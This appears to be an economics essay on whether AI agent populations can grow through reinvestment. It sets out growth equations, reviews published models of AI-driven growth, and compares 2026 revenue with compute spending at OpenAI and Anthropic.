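Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, so the workers have no wages to spend. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so total demand is 200 items, although the machines could produce 10,000. His simplest model works the same way:

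> output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar spent)

Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If 60% of income goes to workers, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar, and baseline spending of 38 gives output of 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. After automation, only 5% of income goes to workers, so the average falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise baseline spending slightly, to 40, but output drops to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

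This version assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. The result depends heavily on that assumption, since with the same baseline spending of 40, output would fall even if workers' share of income dropped only from 60% to just below 57%. Imas also tries a version with investment, but output still falls, to about 37, because interest rates can't go low enough to make all the necessary investment worthwhile. For now, chips and data centres give owners an obvious place to invest their savings, so this problem looks more relevant later.

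Imas describes a slower version of the problem, drawn from *Robots Are Us* by Benzell and colleagues. Young workers' savings pay for machines and other capital, so if automation lowers wages, the next generation has less capital. In one simulation, national income rises 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy. Workers are unlikely to lose almost all their income, rich people will find new things to want, and governments can respond, perhaps by giving citizens shares in a public investment fund. But he thinks weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Weak demand would also mean lower prices for agents, less revenue to reinvest and more idle chips.

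### Variety among copies

A million copies of one model are less varied than a million people, who each have different skills and experience, because the copies share the same weights and often the same blind spots. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) says that AI copies today are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He gives no measurement of how varied the copies are.

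Checking work shows why variety matters. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of the faults in a piece of software. If they miss faults independently, only 0.1% of the faults will get past all three on average. If they are copies that miss the same faults, 10% will, because the second and third reviewers find nothing that the first didn't.

Different instructions, tools and contexts make copies of a model somewhat less alike, and a company can use models from several developers. The choice is limited, though, since nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* ran on three families of models. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to use further training to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

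The assumption therefore fails for today's agents, but the effect on the forecast depends on the job. Customers asking about separate orders can all use the same agent. A company that wants new ideas will get less from the hundredth copy than from the hundredth person, so it will buy fewer copies. The forecast should be lower for research and for agents that check each other's work, but about the same for routine jobs.

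### Working in parallel

Even varied workers can duplicate each other's work. Trammell points out that a company that doubles everything it uses to make goods can make at least twice as many by doing the same thing twice. But in research, making the same discovery twice is worth little more than making it once. Some steps also have to wait for others. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to design changes, try them and learn from the results.

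He proposes that research depends on either the researchers and equipment available or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide the work and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. Software for coordinating teams of agents is one example of this technology. Suppose a developer has 1,000 research agents and software that can coordinate 10,000. If the number of agents quadruples each year and the number the software can coordinate doubles, after four years there will be 256,000 agents, but the software will be able to coordinate only 160,000. From then on, useful research labour will only double each year.

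Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does all AI research. If coordination improves at least as fast as research labour grows, coordination problems don't slow progress. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress accelerates, though less sharply. If it improves more slowly than technology as a whole, research may advance at a faster steady rate without speeding up indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start duplicating work.

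Kremer's data imply that research output rose at least in proportion to human population. This doesn't settle the question for AI agents, because those populations grew by 2% a year at most, and Trammell thinks methods of coordination usually kept up with that growth. Capacity to run agents recently doubled in 5.5 months, about 75 times as fast as the human population at its peak growth rate. But agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain.

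The Foundation for American Innovation essay cites a finding by Bloom and colleagues that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by about 5.5% a year, just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The number of agents could easily grow faster than that, but the essay predicts that the gains from adding more AI researchers will shrink over time without a major technological breakthrough.

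The assumption that more workers keep adding value already holds for separate jobs, as long as customers have enough of them. It is much more doubtful for research. If extra workers stopped adding value there, this wouldn't directly reduce the number of agents handling complaints or invoices, but it would slow improvements in models and chips. It would therefore lower a long-range forecast much more than one for next year.

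### Profit instead of family choice

Human population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, even though they could afford to feed more. Companies have no similar reason to run fewer agents as they get richer, because they add agents when they expect each one to earn more than it costs. A forecast therefore shouldn't assume that growth in the number of agents will slow as incomes rise, as human population growth did.

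Malthus's theory fits agents better than it fits people today, with running costs in place of food. Suppose an agent earns $2 an hour and costs $1.50 to run. Operators will add agents until competition brings earnings down to about $1.50. If running costs fall to $1, they can add more. If instead costs stay at $1.50 and buyers will pay only $1.40, operators will shut agents down, and they can do so in minutes. Agent numbers can therefore fall much faster than a human population, and a forecast should allow for that.

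This describes today's commercial agents fairly well, with exceptions in both directions. Investors may fund agents that lose money in the hope of later profits, which raises the number of agents until the funding stops. Developers may also hold back profitable models for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Power, chips and people's time

In Kremer's model, a fixed amount of land limits how much the human population can grow, because people need food. AI agents instead need electricity and chips, and companies can produce more of both. In the August discussion, Byrnes argued that shortages wouldn't hold AGI back for long, because it could redesign products to avoid any scarce part. He noted that brains run on sugar, water and oxygen, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels.

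That argument is about AGI that can redesign and build its own hardware. Today's agents depend on high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and grid connections, all of which take years to expand. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds a year to the time needed to obtain more. On that assumption, investment would reach around 2035 the level that the trend predicts for around 2030. The one-year figure could easily be wrong, but a forecast that ignores such delays will be too high.

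Today's agents also need people's time, which companies can't manufacture. Suppose each agent needs 15 minutes of human attention for every hour it runs. A person working 40 hours a week could then supervise 160 agent-hours, a little less than one agent running nonstop. If the world's billion or so knowledge workers did nothing else, they could keep about 950 million agents running. Unless agents needed less attention, that ceiling would rise only as fast as the number of knowledge workers. Cutting the attention each agent needs to seven and a half minutes per hour would double the ceiling, whereas doubling it through population growth would take 84 years at the current rate.

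## Modelling reinvestment and the resulting growth path

An operator that spends its agents' earnings on more capacity has more agents earning money the next year. A single equation describes how fast this makes the population grow:

> dN/dt = s × p × N ÷ k − d × N

N is the number of agents running, and dN/dt is its change per year. Each agent's net earnings, p, are what customers pay for its work in a year minus the cost of running it. (Earlier sections used p for a price and for a human population.) The operator spends a share s of those earnings on new capacity, which costs k per agent. A fraction d of the existing capacity retires each year.

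As a hypothetical example, suppose each agent earns its operator $20,000 a year and capacity for another agent costs $20,000. The operator reinvests half of its earnings in new capacity, and a quarter of its capacity retires each year. Reinvestment then adds agents at a rate of 50% a year and retirement removes them at 25%, so the population grows at a continuous rate of 25%, or 28% a year once the new agents' own earnings are included. An operator that starts with 1,000 agents has about 3,500 after five years.

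If earnings fall to $10,000 per agent, new capacity only replaces what retires, and growth stops. If earnings stay at $20,000 and the cost of capacity halves, each agent's earnings pay for one new agent every year, and the population slightly more than doubles annually. In the original example, growth would also stop if the operator replaced its chips after an average of two years instead of four.

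### Adding learning and demand

The equation so far treats earnings and costs as fixed, but both change as the population grows. Capacity gets cheaper with experience, so k is proportional to N^(−b), where b is the steepness of the experience curve. Earnings depend on what customers will pay. Rearranging the demand curve from earlier, N = A × price^(−e), gives:

> price = (A ÷ N)^(1/e)

If the scale of demand, A, grows with the population as N^a, the price is proportional to N^(−(1−a)/e). When a is 0, more agents create no extra demand. When a is 1, doubling the number of agents also doubles the number that customers want at any given price. If net earnings are a fixed share of the price, then:

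> growth rate = s × p ÷ k, which is proportional to N^(b − (1−a)/e)

This leaves out retirement. Growth speeds up as the population rises only if the exponent is positive, which means b > (1 − a) ÷ e.

At a 20% learning rate (b = 0.32), doubling the number of agents cuts the cost of capacity by 20%. If a is 0 and e is 1, the doubling also halves earnings per agent, so each dollar spent on capacity earns 37.5% less and growth slows. If a is 1, earnings per agent don't fall, so each dollar spent on capacity earns 25% more and growth speeds up.

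At a 20% learning rate, growth accelerates only if the elasticity is above 3.1 when a is 0, while any positive elasticity is enough when a is 1. An elasticity of 3.1 is more than twice 1.5, the highest value worth testing given the evidence on demand. With elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a has to exceed 0.84, 0.68 and 0.52 respectively. Acceleration therefore depends mostly on whether a larger population of agents creates more work for agents, which is much less certain for today's agents than for hypothetical AGI.

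Two simplifications make acceleration look easier than it is. The first is that running costs fall along with prices, which may not happen. If customers pay $30,000 a year for an agent that costs $10,000 to run, a one-third fall in the price halves net earnings if the running cost stays the same. The second is that agents use all of the world's chips. If they use half, doubling the number of agents raises cumulative chip production by at most 50%, which lowers the cost of capacity by at most 12% instead of 20%. Doubling a single company's agents would lower that cost much less, so the threshold applies to the whole industry.

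### Slowing, exponential and accelerating growth

The table shows how many times larger the population becomes if each agent initially pays for half a new one a year, none retire, and the learning rate is 20%.

| Growth path | Demand | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | a = 0, e = 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Exponential | a = 0, e = 3.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 12 |
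| Accelerating | a = 1, any e | 1.7 | 7.8 | 160 |

The three paths are hard to tell apart after one year, so a forecaster can't identify the right one from a short run of data.

In the slowing case, retirement eventually stops growth. If a quarter of capacity retires each year, the population levels off at about 2.8 times its starting size, at which point new capacity only replaces what retires. The population might still grow slowly after that, because building replacements adds to experience and lowers costs.

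Research can keep growth going even without acceleration. Suppose a is 0, e is 1 and the cost of capacity falls steadily over time, regardless of the industry's output. If a dollar buys 49% more capacity each year, the recent rate for AI chips, the population eventually grows 49% a year too. Fast growth in the number of agents is therefore not evidence that reinvestment causes it.

Once retirement is included, growth accelerates only if the industry starts above a certain size. If agents earn $8,000 each and capacity costs $20,000 per agent, an industry with 1,000 agents shrinks, because reinvestment replaces only four-fifths of the capacity that retires. At 2,000 agents, capacity would cost 20% less and the industry would break even. Above that size, it would grow at an increasing rate.

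Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, find a similar threshold in a more general model. In their equation, reinvestment adds capital in proportion to K^ζ, where K is existing capital. Reinvestment can produce runaway growth only if ζ is above 1 and the starting capital is above a critical level. In the small model here, ζ corresponds to 1 + b − (1 − a)/e. Jafari and colleagues suggest testing for acceleration by measuring how the rate of improvement changes as capability rises. The same test could use the number of agents, but it would need to separate the effect of reinvestment from the effect of cost reductions that come with time.

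The accelerating path in the table mathematically reaches an infinite population after 6.2 years, but limited supplies of chips and electricity would stop it long before then. In under three years, the population would be growing faster than 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. If chip supply then held growth to 2.5-fold a year, the population would be about 150 times its starting size after 6.2 years. Jafari and colleagues likewise use limits on power and memory bandwidth to show when runaway growth is impossible.

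### Outside finance and construction delays

Companies don't have to wait for agents to earn the money for expansion. If investors provide F dollars a year, the equation becomes:

> dN/dt = (s × p × N + F) ÷ k − d × N

In the example where earnings of $10,000 per agent gave no growth, investors could restore 28% growth by adding $5,000 a year for each agent running. They would then be paying for half of all new capacity, and growth would return to zero if they stopped. In the accelerating case, temporary funding can have a lasting effect, because it could carry the industry with 1,000 agents past the 2,000 it needs to support itself.

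Growth is slower when an operator has to pay investors a return. If the operator in the original example had borrowed the full $20,000 for each agent at 10% interest, it would pay $2,000 a year per agent. If it put half of the remaining $18,000 into new capacity, its agents' earnings would support growth of 22% a year instead of 28%.

Construction takes time as well. If new capacity takes τ years to build, this year's additions depend on the earnings of the smaller population that existed τ years ago. With constant earnings and costs, the continuous growth rate r then solves:

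> r + d = (s × p ÷ k) × e^(−r × τ)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the elasticity. A one-year delay cuts growth in the original example from 28% to 19% a year, and a two-year delay cuts it to 14%. Delays reduce fast growth by a larger proportion, so a one-year delay in the example with half-price capacity cuts growth from 112% to 51% a year. A fixed delay also prevents the accelerating path from reaching infinity on a particular date, though growth still speeds up.

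Outside finance can offset part of the delay by letting a company order capacity before it has the revenue to pay for it. But the company still has to pay for that capacity if demand doesn't arrive on time.

### Published models of the loop

Economists have modelled similar loops in more detail. Their results depend heavily on which variables they let feed back and which they fix in advance.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson adds machines that can fully replace workers to a standard growth model. Companies make as many of these machines as they can profitably use. Hanson assumes that the price of computers halves every two years, regardless of how many computers companies buy. With conservative values for the other parameters, the economy's growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. Those figures imply that the number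 of machine workers grows about 2.2-fold a year, because the economy is growing and each machine is getting cheaper.

Hanson leaves out retirement and construction delays, so these rates are higher than they would otherwise be. He also tests a version in which people keep some jobs because customers want a human. If those jobs keep a fifth of labour's original share of output, the doubling time lengthens from 18 to 27 months.

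When Hanson adds learning from production, growth accelerates without limit if:

> β + φ + γ ÷ (1 − ψ) > 1

Ordinary capital's share of output is β (0.5), and φ (0.23) measures how much experience improves technology in general. The share of output from computers is γ, and ψ (0.89) is the steepness of their experience curve. When γ is 0.02, the left side is 0.91. If computers take over one percentage point of output from human workers, γ rises to 0.03 and the left side exceeds 1.

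That extreme sensitivity comes from the steep experience curve, since 0.89 implies a learning rate of 46%. With a 20% learning rate and the other values unchanged, computers' share of output would have to exceed 18%. Hanson chose ψ as if experience had caused all past price declines. Experience probably caused only part of them, so the true threshold is likely to be much higher than 3%.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, lets more parts of the reinvestment loop vary. Output pays for chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software. These investments let AI do more kinds of tasks and increase the number of "digital workers" available for each. The extra output then pays for further investment. Each year, an imaginary planner chooses what share of output to reinvest to maximise the value of present and future consumption. Expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly, and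 energy can limit growth.

Users choose the assumptions, so GATE is a tool for comparing scenarios rather than a single forecast. They can add uncertainty about whether more computing power will automate more work, and this uncertainty would tend to reduce investment. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model simplifies demand and leaves out limits on training data. The model also does not simulate competition between companies. A real company may expand to take customers from a rival, or hold back because it can't capture all the benefits of its research.

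Tobias Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a RAND report, comes closest to modelling agent numbers directly. In its "Agent World", the number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware. Each year, the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of output on this hardware, its price falls 15%, and 10% of the stock is retired. More agents produce more output, which pays for more hardware. The agents also do research, which makes all workers more productive.

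Sytsma compares this with a "Tool World" in which AI only assists people. Across many simulations, the economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World. The two most important factors are how many agents a unit of hardware can run and how much of output goes into hardware, which correspond to k and s in the small model. AI capital spending is already well above the bottom of his range, since Epoch AI estimates that it is approaching 1% of world output.

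In different places, the report puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three, 3.6 and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. But a growth advantage of 3.8 percentage points a year would make it only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median advantage of 2.6 points would make it about 1.7 times as large. A few simulations with explosive growth probably raise the average, so 1.7 is a better guide to the typical result. Sytsma also assumes that every agent is at least as productive as an average worker and that companies deploy agents without safety problems or disruption. He presents the results as an upper bound.

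In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers what happens in the long run if computers can do all valuable work. He finds that computers eventually do all the work that growth requires, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. People can still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power grows faster than the population.

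In that economy, extra computing power never loses its value, much as if a were 1. But Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing and doesn't model where the money for it comes from, so his model can't show whether reinvestment would be enough to sustain that growth.

The long run he describes could also be far away. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take 12 to 17 years to match the brains of 8.3 billion people. Labour could still have a large share of income at that point.

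Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more people or other outside resources. They measure each link in a loop by an elasticity, like that of demand to price, and multiply the links together. Progress accelerates if three channels add up to more than 1:

- Better models find better algorithms, which produce better models.
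- Better models bring in money for training and data.
- Better models bring in money for experiments and for running more AI researchers, who find better algorithms.

The last channel includes the inference loop, which connects most directly to the number of agents. Revenue buys inference capacity to run more research agents, and their discoveries lead to models that earn more. This can cause self-sustaining acceleration in growth even if the algorithm loop is too weak to cause it alone.

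Cunningham and colleagues have enough data to estimate only the algorithm loop. For that loop to sustain acceleration on its own, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research effort by 15%. They calculate about 9% per point, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported while the company's models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect has been getting stronger.

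At 9%, the algorithm loop contributes a little under 0.6 of the required 1, so present feedback looks too weak without the money loops. If training were the only other channel, each point would need to raise the training budget by about 7% to supply the rest. Nobody has yet shown whether the money loops are strong enough to make up the difference. They would also act more slowly than the algorithm loop, because the money must first be spent on building data centres.

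| Model | What feeds back | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Output pays for machine workers. Computer prices fall independently in the main version. | 45% growth a year, or acceleration with strong learning |
| *GATE* | Output pays for computing and research | Depends on the chosen scenario |
| Sytsma | Output pays for hardware to run agents, and agents do research | 3.8 points faster growth on average, as an upper bound |
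| Restrepo | Nothing pays for computing, because its growth is an assumption | Output grows as fast as computing power |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Better models improve algorithms and raise money for computing | The algorithm loop alone appears too weak for acceleration |

### Revenue and compute spending today

Revenue at the leading developers has grown fast enough to finance a strong reinvestment loop. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI.

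Anthropic's revenue therefore grew by over 20% for each point its models gained on Epoch AI's index over a similar period, far more than the 7% calculated above. But much of that growth may have come from customers discovering abilities the models already had or switching from competitors, so the effect of better models alone could be much smaller.

The table compares revenue with spending on computing. The figures for Anthropic's nine-month periods are based on the totals and percentage increases in Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), a news report on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

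| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion, annualised in August | $16 billion | $1.23 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Over $40 billion, annualised in August | $50 billion planned | About $1.25 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 | About $2.6 billion | About $4.4 billion | $1.71 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | About $18.8 billion | $0.57 |
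| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Nearly $10 billion | $0.59 |

OpenAI's revenue and compute spending both roughly tripled, as they would if it reinvested a fixed share of its revenue in compute. But its compute spending exceeded its revenue, so customers can't have paid for all of it. Even if OpenAI had no other costs, investors would need to cover about a fifth of its planned compute spending in 2026.

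Anthropic's revenue grew about 13-fold while its compute spending grew about fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's annualised compute spending was close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Compute spending now takes a much smaller share of revenue than it did a year earlier, partly because revenue grew faster than Anthropic could obtain more computing power.

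The two companies' ratios are hard to compare because they account for sales through cloud companies differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all of this revenue and pays for the computing power. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing power. On $100 of sales that needed $50 of computing, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $50 of compute cost, while OpenAI would have recorded $20 of revenue and no compute cost.

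These ratios differ from the model's reinvestment share, s, because compute spending covers serving existing customers, training new models and running experiments as well as expanding capacity for agents. To estimate s, a forecaster would need to know how much agents earn after running costs and how much of that pays for additional agent capacity, and neither company reports this.

### How much investors pay

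The share of Anthropic's operating costs that investors fund appears to have fallen sharply. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* cites a December 2025 projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Revenue would cover less than half of the company's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion, so revenue covered about 97% of costs. The two loss measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain the change.

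Anthropic's much larger net losses are misleading here. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but much of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and related liabilities. When the estimated value of what Anthropic owes investors rises, its accounts record a loss, but that loss is not money spent on chips.

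Operating results also understate how much the expansion relies on outside money. The companies that rent computing power to Anthropic pay for the chips and buildings first and recover the cost later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* found nearly $50 billion of debt tied to an American data-centre programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders had arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. They were lending against expected revenue, so some of the spending on computing power came before agents had earned the money for it.

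The large cloud companies are another source of finance. Their capital spending is growing about 70% a year and uses most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. Much of that profit comes from older businesses such as advertising and ordinary cloud services. The number of agents could keep growing for a while on this money even if agents earned too little to pay for their own expansion.

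Higher chip rental prices have also weakened the reinvestment loop. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year because supply was tight. A 30% rise in k would cut growth in the original example from 28% to 14% a year. Better software may have offset some of the increase by allowing each chip to run more agents.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, almost all of it on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is relying on rapid growth. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) notes that the company had very large cash reserves at the end of June, but will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.

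Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed from about 2.5-fold in the second quarter to 1.5-fold in the third, and its operating profit of $974 million turned into the $567 million loss. Growth of 1.5-fold a quarter is about fivefold a year, which would be enough to keep up with fourfold growth in compute spending. But if revenue only doubled over the next year while compute spending quadrupled, Anthropic would spend about $160 billion a year on compute and take in $136 billion. Investors would have to cover the difference and all of Anthropic's other costs, or the company would have to expand more slowly.
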